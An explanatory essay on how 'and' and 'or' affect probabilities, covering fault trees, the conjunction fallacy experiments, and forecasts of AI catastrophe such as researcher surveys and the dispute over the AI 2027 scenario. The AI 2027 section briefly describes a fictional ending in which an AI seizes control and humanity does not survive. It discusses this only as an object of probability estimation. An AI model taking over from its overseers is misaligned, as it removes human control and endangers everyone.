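# Conjunction and disjunction in estimating the probability of catastrophes from new technologies

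## What do "and" and "or" do to a probability?

People who estimate the risk of a catastrophe from a new technology usually have no past cases to count, so they reason from descriptions of what the catastrophe would require and how it could happen. A conjunction ("A and B") happens only if all of several stated things happen. A disjunction ("A or B") happens if at least one of them does. Risk analysts build models of both types. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines a conjunctive model as one in which several conditions must occur together to cause the disaster. In a disjunctive model, any one of the conditions is enough. Real disasters mix the two, since A and B together might cause one, or C might do it alone.

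Engineers draw combinations of "and" and "or" conditions as fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes. The same few rules of arithmetic apply whether the failure is a stuck valve or the end of a civilisation.

### Counting cases

A throw of a fair die has six equally likely outcomes. Three are even (2, 4 and 6) and three are less than 4 (1, 2 and 3), but only 2 is both. So "even" and "less than 4" each have a probability of 3 in 6, while "even and less than 4" has a probability of 1 in 6. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, because every outcome that fits both descriptions also fits each one.

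Under the conjunction rule, "A and B" is never more probable than A alone or B alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called this perhaps the simplest law of probability.

"A and B" is exactly as probable as A when B is certain given A, or when A has no chance of happening. For example, "the number is 2" has a probability of 1 in 6, and so does "the number is 2 and it is even", because 2 is even. Adding a detail to a story therefore lowers the story's probability, though perhaps only slightly, unless the detail already follows from the rest.

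The rule also holds when, unlike with a die, the outcomes are not equally likely and the event cannot be repeated. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a man in the next seat on a plane. The probability that he is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed, even though this is one particular man. The same is true of a catastrophe that could happen only once. The rule holds whether or not A and B influence each other.

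Outside games of chance and random sampling, Tversky and Kahneman point out, probability theory only constrains how probabilities relate to one another and does not determine their values. One person can consistently give a war next year a 1% chance while another gives it 20%, but neither can consistently give "a war that begins with a cyberattack" a higher probability than "a war".

### What an extra condition costs

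The price of an added condition is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Multiplying by it gives the joint probability, the probability that both things happen. This is the chain rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The probability of rolling an even number on the die is 1/2. One of the three even numbers is less than 4, so the probability of rolling less than 4, given an even number, is 1/3. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/6, as before.

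Suppose a regional power failure has a 10% chance of happening next year, and 60% of such failures come from storms. The chance of a failure caused by a storm is then 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%, and the chance of a failure with another cause is 4%. If a quarter of the storm failures happen in January, the chance of a failure caused by a January storm is 1.5%. The probability falls as the description narrows, but the chance of a failure from any cause is still 10%.

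The 60% is the probability that a storm was the cause, given a failure, which is different from the probability of a failure given a storm. If the region has a 30% chance of a severe storm next year, and no weaker storm can bring down the grid, then the probability that a severe storm would cause a failure is 0.06 / 0.30, or 20%. A forecaster can start with the probability of a failure or the probability of a severe storm, whichever is easier to estimate, since 0.10 × 0.60 and 0.30 × 0.20 both give a 6% chance of a failure caused by a storm.

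Longer chains work the same way. For three events, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* of 1981 writes it out, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each factor is the probability of one condition given that all the earlier ones hold, so the last factor may be far higher or far lower than the probability of C by itself.

The conditions drop out only when the events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the others unchanged. Then P(B given A) equals P(B), and the joint probability is the product P(A) × P(B). Successive tosses of a fair coin are independent, but many other events only seem to be. The handbook gives the example of drawing two cards from a pack without putting the first one back. The chance of getting at least one ace is 0.149, and the chance of at least one king is the same.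 Multiplying them gives 0.022, but the true chance of getting an ace and a king is 0.012.

The handbook then invites the reader to argue, wrongly, that the two events would have been independent if the first card had gone back into the pack. The two *draws* would be independent, but "an ace turns up" and "a king turns up" still would not be, because an ace on one draw leaves only the other draw for a king. The true probability of getting both would again be about 0.012, while multiplying the two probabilities gives about 0.022. Since this mistake appears in a standard engineering manual, in an example as simple as a pack of cards, forecasters of wars and laboratory accidents should be slow to assume independence.

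### Several routes to the same event

For "or", the natural first move is to add. On the die, "even or less than 4" covers every outcome except the 5, so its probability is 5 in 6. Adding 3/6 and 3/6 gives 1, which is too much, because the sum counts the 2 twice. The "or" rule takes the overlap out once:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If A and B can't both happen, their overlap is zero and adding their probabilities gives the right answer. Otherwise the sum is too high. With three events, you add the three probabilities, subtract the three pairwise overlaps, and add back the triple overlap. With more events, the calculation soon becomes tedious.

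There is a shortcut. "At least one route succeeds" is the same event as "not every route fails", so:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − P(all fail)

Suppose any of three independent events would cause a disaster, and each has a 4% chance of happening next year. The chance that none happens is 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96, or 88.5%, so the chance of a disaster is 11.5%. Adding the three probabilities gives 12%. The *Fault Tree Handbook* calls this sum the "rare event approximation" and puts it within about ten percent of the true value when each probability is below 0.1, with any error overstating the probability. That is reasonable for two or three events, but with thirty independent events of 4% each, the sum would be 120% and the true figure about 71%.

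The shortcut also means that whether a risk is conjunctive or disjunctive depends on the outcome being discussed. If any of three routes leads to disaster, safety requires avoiding all three, so safety is a conjunction. If a disaster needs five conditions, the absence of any one is enough to prevent it, so safety is a disjunction.

(The similar-sounding "disjunction effect" in Tversky and Shafir's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* of 1992 is a different finding, not meant here, about people who would choose an option if they knew that an event had happened, and also if they knew that it hadn't, but who may pass it up while they don't know.)

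### When the causes are linked

The 11.5% figure assumes that the causes are independent. If they tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower, because they more often strike in the same year. Suppose a shared trigger with a 2% chance sets off all three causes at once, and each cause also has an independent chance of occurring that brings its total probability to 4%. The chance of at least one is then 7.9%. If the three causes always occurred together, it would be 4%.

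| How the three 4% causes are related | At least one happens | All three happen |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever occur together | 12% | 0% |
| Independent | 11.5% | 0.0064% |
| Half of each cause's 4% comes from a shared trigger | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Always occur together | 4% | 4% |

The right-hand column changes in the opposite direction, and by much more. The shared trigger makes all three events about 300 times as likely to happen together as they would be if they were independent.

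Backup systems exist so that a disaster requires several failures at once. If three backup pumps each have a 4% probability of failing, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together only about once in 15,625 tries. The probability is much higher if the same technician made the same mistake on all three. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) lists real examples of such common causes, including check valves installed backwards and not tested afterwards. The handbook warns that leaving out common causes can lead to a serious underestimate of the probability of the failure under study.

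Often nobody knows how the causes are linked. The separate probabilities still set limits, which carry the name of the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For two events:

- "A and B" has a probability of at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B).
- "A or B" has a probability of at least the larger of P(A) and P(B) and at most P(A) + P(B) (or 1, if the sum is greater).

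The upper limit on "and" is the conjunction rule again. The lower limit is the worst case, in which no two conditions ever fail together. If a plan needs five conditions, each 90% likely, then each has a 10% chance of failing, and in the worst case the chance that one of them fails is 50%. The probability that all five hold is therefore at least 50% and at most 90%. If the conditions were independent, it would be 59%. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves both pairs of limits for any number of events, including events that are themselves conditional on something else.

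One cannot narrow these limits without learning more about the links. For "and", *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2016) points out that, for any figure between the limits, one can construct events with the given separate probabilities and exactly that joint probability. The same result for "or" follows from De Morgan's laws, by which "at least one succeeds" is equivalent to "not every one fails".

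When events are rare, assuming independence gives a probability near one end of the possible range. For the three causes with a 4% probability each, the chance of at least one must lie between 4% and 12%, and independence gives 11.5%. The chance of all three must lie between 0% and 4%, and independence gives 0.0064%. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence may therefore overstate the chance of at least one cause by a factor of almost three, but may understate the chance of all three by a factor of 625.

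In *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, Iskandar (2026) writes that analysts using one family of risk methods very often assume independence and rarely examine that assumption, although the inputs often have a common source. For instance, a treatment's benefits and side effects may share a biological mechanism, or two estimates may come from the same study. In Iskandar's worked example, analyses that ignored or simplified these links gave a narrower range of plausible outcomes.

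### Why the rules bind beliefs

These rules are easy to accept for dice, but they are also meant to constrain opinions about an event that will happen once or never. The traditional argument is that opinions which break the rules can be turned into a sure loss. Suppose someone gives a power failure a 5% chance and a power failure caused by a storm a 7% chance, and will buy or sell bets at those prices. A bettor sells him a 7-cent ticket that pays a dollar if a storm causes a failure, and buys from him a 5-cent ticket that pays a dollar if there is any failure. If a storm causes a failure, the bettor pays a dollar on the first ticket and collects a dollar on the second. The bettor keeps at least 2 cents in every case.

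A set of bets like this is a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an even simpler example, in which a person believes a claim and its negation each to degree 0.51, and so pays $1.02 for two bets that together return exactly $1. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts for a finite collection of events are safe from every Dutch book if and only if they fit some probability distribution.

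Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used de Finetti's theorem to test 15 AI models on forecasts of share prices. In one especially bad case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in a band just below zero, 0.3833 to a return in the band just above it, and 0.8167 to a return in either band. The bands don't overlap, so the last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. Anyone who could buy the two narrow bets and sell the wide one at those prices would gain 0.0334 whatever the market did. Models were less consistent when the questions linked two shares or several days. Violations of the conjunction rule itself seem to be less common. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, found them in 0 to 10% of test items across five models.

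However, consistent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. No one can make a Dutch book against him, but his forecasts will be wrong.

### Naming a technology and introducing it

In the earlier example, the power grid had a 10% chance of failing. "A power failure that starts with a fault in the grid's AI control software" is a narrower description than "a power failure", so its probability can't be above 10% and is probably much lower.

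But suppose the operator is still deciding whether to install the software. Installing it may create a new way for the power to fail, which could raise the chance of a power failure from any cause from 10% to, say, 12%. So mentioning the software in a story about a power failure makes that story less likely, even though installing the software may make a power failure more likely.

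## Why can a more detailed catastrophe seem more likely?

A power failure caused by faulty AI software can't be more probable than a power failure, but it may well sound more probable because it comes with an explanation. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people make this mistake about real events. They asked 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Half the students were asked about a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half were asked about an earthquake in California that would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people.

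The students answered on a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Their average estimate (a geometric mean, which suits a scale that rises by multiples) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. Any flood caused by a Californian earthquake is also a flood in North America, so the second estimate should not have been higher than the first.

Professionals did no better when Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. In another pair of questions, the general event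 was a 30% drop in American oil consumption, and the detailed version added a dramatic rise in oil prices.

| Event | Added cause | Event alone | Event with cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Break in US-Soviet relations | Invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |

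All three differences were statistically significant, and the inconsistency is larger than the ratios suggest. If an invasion of Poland accounted for half of the total chance of a break in relations, a forecaster who gave 0.47% to the invasion and the break together should have given 0.94% to a break for any reason, almost seven times what the other group gave it.

### When the same person sees both statements

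Each person in these experiments saw only one version of a question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman therefore reserved the term "conjunction fallacy" for cases in which one person compares the two statements directly, and they found many such cases too.

In one problem, 115 students read about a health survey of a representative sample of adult men in British Columbia. The researchers had picked one participant, Mr. F., by chance. The students were asked which was more probable: that Mr. F. had had one or more heart attacks, or that he had had one or more heart attacks and was over 55. Most of them (58%) chose the second answer.

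Tversky and Kahneman then removed the link between age and heart attacks by assigning the two facts to unrelated men. Participants chose between "Mr. F. has had one or more heart attacks" and a statement that added that a Mr. G. was over 55. The share who chose the longer statement fell to 29%.

The form of the question mattered as much as the link. When 147 students estimated what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one, 65% of them gave a higher figure for the second group. Another 117 students estimated how many men in a sample of 100 belonged in each group, and only 25% of them made this mistake. A student who has just estimated that 20 of the 100 men have had heart attacks is unlikely to say that 30 have had one and are also over 55. The error rate dropped to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the 100 men were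 over 55 and then how many belonged in each group.

People may misread the shorter statement. A student who sees "heart attack" next to "heart attack and over 55" might take the first to mean a heart attack in a younger man. Tversky and Kahneman found little sign of this kind of misreading among physicians, who ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, 91% of the physicians ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone, but 60 of the 62 who were asked said they had not taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one.

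People also make this mistake when they place bets, so the word "probable" is not its only cause. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a chosen sequence of colours came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never come up without the shorter one coming up too. Yet 65% of the students bet on the longer sequence, whose share of greens is closer to the die's.

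### Resemblance, causes and noise

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known explanation is representativeness, the tendency to judge how probable something is by how well it matches a mental picture. Their example is Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Asked which was more probable, 85% of 142 students chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". Rankings by probability almost exactly matched other students' rankings of how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

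People have stereotypes of political scenarios, too. In 1982, a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic crisis made a better story than a diplomatic crisis with no stated cause. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a lawyer who supplies a motive or an analyst who supplies a cause makes an account more coherent, even though the added detail can only lower its probability.

Resemblance doesn't explain the heart attack problem, because the students had no description of Mr. F. to compare with the statement. But the two parts of the statement were linked. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when one thing could cause another, people naturally consider how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. This conditional probability can be far higher than the joint probability. In the power grid example, a severe storm had a 20% chance of causing a failure, but the chance of both a storm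 and a failure was only 6%. Someone who starts from the 20% and lowers it too little may give the combination a higher probability than the 10% chance of any failure.

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people had mistaken the joint question for the conditional one by asking 55 other students what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack. Their average answer was 59%. The students who had committed the fallacy had given an average of 45% for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack. If they had confused the two questions, the averages should have been about the same. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people don't substitute the conditional probability for the joint one, but use it as an anchor, which raises their estimate of the joint probability.

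A third explanation needs neither stereotypes nor causes. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people follow the laws of probability but make random slips. In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by looking through remembered episodes and counting those in which it happened. Each time, there is a small chance *d* of misreading the episode, in either direction. The average estimate is then:

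average estimate of A = P(A) + d − 2d × P(A)

With a misreading rate of 10%, an event with a true probability of 1% gets an average estimate of 10.8%, and one with a true probability of 0.1% gets 10.1%. Misreadings therefore raise the estimates for rare events to nearly the same level. Individual estimates vary around these averages, so a person will often give the rarer event the higher estimate by chance.

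Costello and Watts tested their model using the "or" rule, which requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equal zero. In their model, each of the four estimates is biased, but the biases cancel because two are added and two are subtracted. In two experiments, the value of this expression, calculated from people's estimates, was very close to zero on average. Costello and Watts argue that rules of thumb with no basis in probability theory would be unlikely to produce errors that cancel so closely.

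Noise could account for part of the heart attack results. Suppose that 30% of the men are over 55 and that 8% have had a heart attack, most of them over 55. Then "heart attack and over 55" might apply to 6% of the men, which is close enough to 8% for random errors to reverse the order quite often. When the two facts are about unrelated men, the joint probability is only 2.4%, so reversals should be rarer. The fall from 58% to 29% therefore doesn't show on its own that thinking about causes led to the errors, because removing the link also made the longer statement much less probable.

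But if people misread both events at the same rate, noise of this kind can't raise the average estimate for "A and B" above the average for A, and no more than half of the people should reverse the order. The 65% in the percentage version of the heart attack problem and the 85% for Linda are both above that limit. Random slips also can't explain why whole groups gave higher estimates to the earthquake and flood, or to the invasion and diplomatic break, so something must have pushed those answers in one direction.

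### Were the forecasters only reminded?

Added detail may reasonably raise people's estimates, because it can give them a useful hint. Most people would be unsure whether any number from 90 to 99 divides 8,051 exactly. If asked whether 97 does, they could check that 97 × 83 is 8,051 and answer with certainty. The narrower question gets the more confident answer because it includes the number to check.

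Perhaps the forecasters in Istanbul who considered only a break in relations never thought of Poland, while the other group read about it in the question. Yudkowsky observes in *Conjunction Fallacy*, a blog post about the experiment, that because the groups were separate, nobody could have taken "a break in relations" to mean "a break without an invasion". But this also means that the two groups may have had different things in mind. A reader who commented on the post pointed out that even if people know they would give the detailed version a higher figure, this doesn't tell them which figure is wrong.

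Some of Tversky and Kahneman's results favour the idea that an added detail acts as a reminder. They describe the mention of the Californian earthquake this way. They suspect that the effect was weaker for oil than for Poland because anyone who imagines a large fall in oil consumption will think of high prices unprompted. They also gave 171 students a list of possible findings about a convicted smuggler under police investigation. When the list included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", 23% of the students ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did. In other problems of this type, adding a motive tended to raise the estimate if the motive was plausible and did not come to mind at once.

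To separate the reminder from the added detail, one needs a statement that mentions the detail without requiring it. Tversky and Kahneman wrote one for Linda, in which she is a bank teller "whether or not" she is an active feminist. Logically this means the same as "Linda is a bank teller". Separate groups rated the three statements on a nine-point scale of probability:

| Statement about Linda | Average rating |
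|---|---|
| Bank teller | 3.3 |
| Bank teller, whether or not she is a feminist | 3.9 |
| Bank teller and feminist | 4.5 |

Merely mentioning feminism produced half of the increase. The other half appeared only when the statement required Linda to be a feminist. Being reminded of feminism can't explain that half, because both groups had read about it. Being a feminist wouldn't cause Linda to work in a bank, so the split could be different when the added detail is a cause of the event, as an earthquake can be of a flood. The equivalent wording for floods would be "a deadly flood, whether or not an earthquake causes it".

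The heart attack problem is also evidence that reminders are not the whole explanation, because each student had both statements on the page and could use any hint in the longer one when judging the shorter one.

Suppose, though, that a forecaster really had overlooked the possibility of an invasion of Poland. She gave a break in relations a probability of 0.14%, and after reading the longer question she gives the invasion and the break together 0.47%. She must now raise her estimate for a break from any cause to at least 0.47%, and higher if it could happen in other ways. If she was only responding to a good story, she should lower the 0.47% instead. Replacing a general description with a list of the ways it could happen is known as unpacking.

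A forecaster can partly check a detailed story by estimating its parts separately. If she thinks an invasion has a 1% chance, and that a break in diplomatic relations would follow 30% of the time, then the chance of both is 0.3%. Tversky and Kahneman think this calculation gives some protection against overrating detailed stories, although the estimate for each part still rests on intuition.

### What AI researchers answered

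The largest survey of AI researchers on these questions shows a similar pattern. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023, about 15% of those they contacted, all of whom had published at six leading AI venues. They asked for the probability of human extinction, or of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in three wordings, and each person saw only one. Two of the wordings had also appeared in a smaller survey in 2022.

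| What would cause the catastrophe | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

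Losing control of AI systems is only one way in which AI advances could end in catastrophe. In the same survey, 73% of those who rated a list of worrying scenarios said that AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, warranted substantial or extreme concern. The first row should therefore have the higher figures, but in both years the second row does.

The medians differ by a factor of two, but this may overstate the discrepancy because the answers seem to cluster at round numbers. In both years, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points for the first question and 29 for the second. Ranges from 1% to 20% and from 1% to 30% would give exactly these widths. If many people choose either 5% or 10%, and few pick anything in between, a slight change in opinion can double the median.

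The means differ by much less. In 2023 the gap was 3.2 points, about a fifth of the lower mean. That is still about 2.7 times its standard error, which measures how much such a gap would vary from sample to sample, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The 2022 gap was wider, at 4.8 points, but it was only about 1.8 times its standard error because there were so few respondents.

The question with the 100-year limit also narrows the event, but it adds no cause or story. Its mean was slightly lower than that of the general question, as it should be, though the gap is small enough to be chance. Adding a mechanism, by contrast, raised the estimates.

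Any of the explanations for the Polish invasion might apply here. The words "human inability to control" may have reminded some researchers of a danger they hadn't considered. Others may have thought mainly about what would follow if humans couldn't control such systems, and given too little weight to the chance that humans could. The survey can't distinguish between these two possibilities. If the wording reminded researchers of a danger they had missed, 5% was too low as a median for AI catastrophe in general. But 10% was too high for loss of control if their estimates were closer to the probability of catastrophe given that humans had already lost control.

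Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent. They varied the wording partly to learn how much it affects the answers, and the medians of 5% and 10% were close to those from a separate question on how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity. They take this as a sign that people who expected an "extremely bad" outcome were mostly thinking of extinction or something comparable.

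That separate question asked people to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among kinds of outcome. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. One would expect its mean to be higher than the 14% to 19% for the extinction questions, because the category also includes other disasters and the question assumes that very powerful AI arrives. Nearly the same people answered both kinds of question, although having to split a fixed total may have affected their answers.

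The forecasts of when such machines will arrive are even more inconsistent. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do the same for every *occupation* only by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and offer several possible reasons. For example, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after questions on particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. They count differences of this size as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

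In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked the audience at a Harvard talk an adapted version of the general extinction question. The talk was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered both before and after the event. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

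These people had chosen to attend a talk with that title, so their answers don't show what AI researchers thought in 2026. The wording had also changed. Kestin and Soares told the audience to assume that companies developing AI would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which is different from adding that detail to the predicted outcome. "AI causes extinction and nobody impedes the companies" can't be more probable than "AI causes extinction". But the probability of extinction *given* that nobody impedes the companies can be much higher, and a respondent who raised her estimate for that reason would not be making a mistake.

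The change during the evening is harder to interpret. People who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while the ten self-described experts lowered theirs by 4. The newcomers may have learned of dangers they had never considered, or they may have responded to a well-told story, and either would produce the same numbers.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

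*AI 2027* is one of the most widely read stories about AI. It was published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company builds increasingly capable AI systems, each of which speeds up the work on the next. In the darker of its two endings, the AI takes over and humanity does not survive.

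The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called the story "a house of improbable longshots" and compared its appeal to that of the Linda problem. As an illustration, he supposed that the scenario needs eight independent events, each with a 5% chance. The chance that all eight happen is then about 1 in 26 billion. He considered 5% generous, and concluded that the chance of the story's dark ending within a decade was "indistinguishable from zero".

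Marcus is right that every added step lowers the probability of the story. But his figure depends heavily on the assumption, which he made for simplicity, that the steps are independent. The steps in *AI 2027* build on one another. For instance, an AI system very good at AI research would make the next breakthrough more likely. If the first step has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the product is about 1 in 2,600, which is ten million times his figure. Any such number also goes out of date as steps come true and drop out of the calculation.

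Marcus's 1 in 26 billion is an estimate for one particular chain of events, and the probability of an AI takeover by any route and at any time could be far higher. He writes that if one of the long shots arrives late, the entire timeline moves back. The story would then be wrong about the date, but the catastrophe could still happen in 2035 or 2045. Marcus partly concedes this, since he highly doubted that human-level AI would arrive within three years but would not promise that it wouldn't within ten.

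The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* answers a closely related criticism from a writer whose rival scenario has a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delaying AI into the next decade. It accepts that such things could happen. Suppose that a crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance. A story made of the most likely events would leave out all three, because each probably won't happen, even though at least one of them probably will.

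If the three shocks are independent, the chance of no shock is 34%. The chance of a crash alone is 15%, and each of the other two shocks alone has the same chance. The chance of all three together is under 3%. A future without shocks is therefore more likely than any other single combination, but the chance of at least one shock is 66%.

For this reason the AI Futures Project distinguishes between its modal date, the most likely one, and its median date, which is equally likely to be too early or too late. Shocks mostly cause delay, so the median is later. When the story came out, Kokotajlo's modal year for an explosive acceleration in AI progress was still 2027, but his median had moved to 2028, as his co-author Scott Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander and others on the team had later medians. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning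 there was roughly a one-in-five chance that AI would progress at least that fast.

Alexander's one in five and Marcus's 1 in 26 billion are mostly answers to different questions. Alexander's figure is about speed, whichever events produce it, while Marcus's is about a sequence of specified events. The real disagreement is over the individual steps, and the rules of probability can't settle it. Marcus saw no convincing explanation of how the fictional company would make its systems reliable or get them to learn continuously, and he thought the scenario didn't take into account the long history of missed deadlines in AI.

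People who largely agree with *AI 2027* have also criticised its method. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, Max Harms expected humans to lose control of AI on nearly the same schedule in his own likeliest scenario. But he warned that repeatedly choosing the most plausible next step leads to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take because one imagines everything going to plan. He predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* as too fast for this reason. Adding a few strange events would make the story more realistic in one way, he noted, because strange events do happen, but it would also make the story less likely to come true, because those particular events probably wouldn't happen.

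Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios can be highly misleading as a way to estimate probabilities, but thought that they could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. *AI 2027* expressed only the hope that its story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare.

Details also give critics something to disagree with. Alexander said that he wanted *AI 2027* to be concrete enough for readers to call it totally wrong and write their own scenario. Lunt quotes this remark in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and then does both. Harms went through the scenario month by month and objected, among other things, that several companies would probably be nearly level in the race, whereas *AI 2027* has a single leader. The bare claim that AI might be dangerous would be hard to criticize so specifically.

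The AI Futures Project also invited sceptics to bet against it. Most of the offers depended on whether AI progress would accelerate explosively in 2027 or 2028, so the group asked for conditional bets, of the form "if that happens, then X will happen". Such bets are about the probability of a single step in the scenario, assuming the earlier ones happen, so someone who thinks the first step very unlikely can still have a useful opinion about a later one.

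Under the conjunction rule, an outcome is at least as likely as any detailed story that includes it. A reader who gives the whole takeover story in *AI 2027* a 1% chance must give an AI takeover of any kind at least a 1% chance. The rule sets no upper limit, so a reader who finds the story absurd still has to consider the other ways a takeover might happen.

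## Why do lists of possible causes change an estimate?

People tend to underestimate the probability of an event that could happen in any of several ways, although a vivid story can make them overestimate the probability that several things will all happen. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, offered people choices between a bet on a single event and a bet on a series of events. The single bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. Most people preferred to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time, although the chance of winning was only 48% (0.9⁷). But most people preferred the single bet to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which had a 52% chance of winning.

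The third bet loses only if all seven draws come up in the bag's 90% colour, so its chance of losing equals the second bet's chance of winning. Bar-Hillel's results suggest that people start from the probability of a single draw and don't adjust it enough. People who start at 90% would then overestimate the second bet's 48% chance of winning, and people who start at 10% would underestimate the third bet's 52% chance.

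People overestimate a plan's chance of success when they judge it by the chance that each step will succeed. A project with twelve independent steps, each 95% likely to succeed, has a 54% chance of getting through all of them. A manager who has the 95% in mind will expect to finish. The chance that at least one step fails is 46%, but it seems remote because each step has only a 5% chance of failing. A nuclear reactor has the same structure if the failure of any one essential part will stop it.

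For a catastrophe, the bias can go in either direction. People will tend to overestimate the probability of a disaster that requires a long series of likely steps. But if a disaster could happen in any of fifty independent ways, each with a 1% chance, its total probability is 39%, and someone who starts from the 1% will probably give a much lower estimate.

### A car that won't start

Bar-Hillel's bettors knew that there would be seven draws, but anyone who estimates the risk of a real failure must first think of the ways it could happen, or trust someone else's list. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested what people do when the list is incomplete. They showed some college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches and a residual category, "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting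 failures came from each branch. Other students saw a tree with three of the named branches missing.

If those students had allowed for the missing causes, they would have moved the probability of the missing branches into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

| Cause of the failure | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29 students) | Second short tree (26 students) |
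|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other problems" if students had allowed for the missing branches | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

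The branches missing from the first short tree had accounted for 39 of every 100 failures in the full one. The students assigned only about 6 of those 39 to "all other problems" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. With the second short tree, they assigned about 15 of 53 to "all other problems". In a follow-up study, people who saw a short tree also thought that failures to start, of any kind, were less likely.

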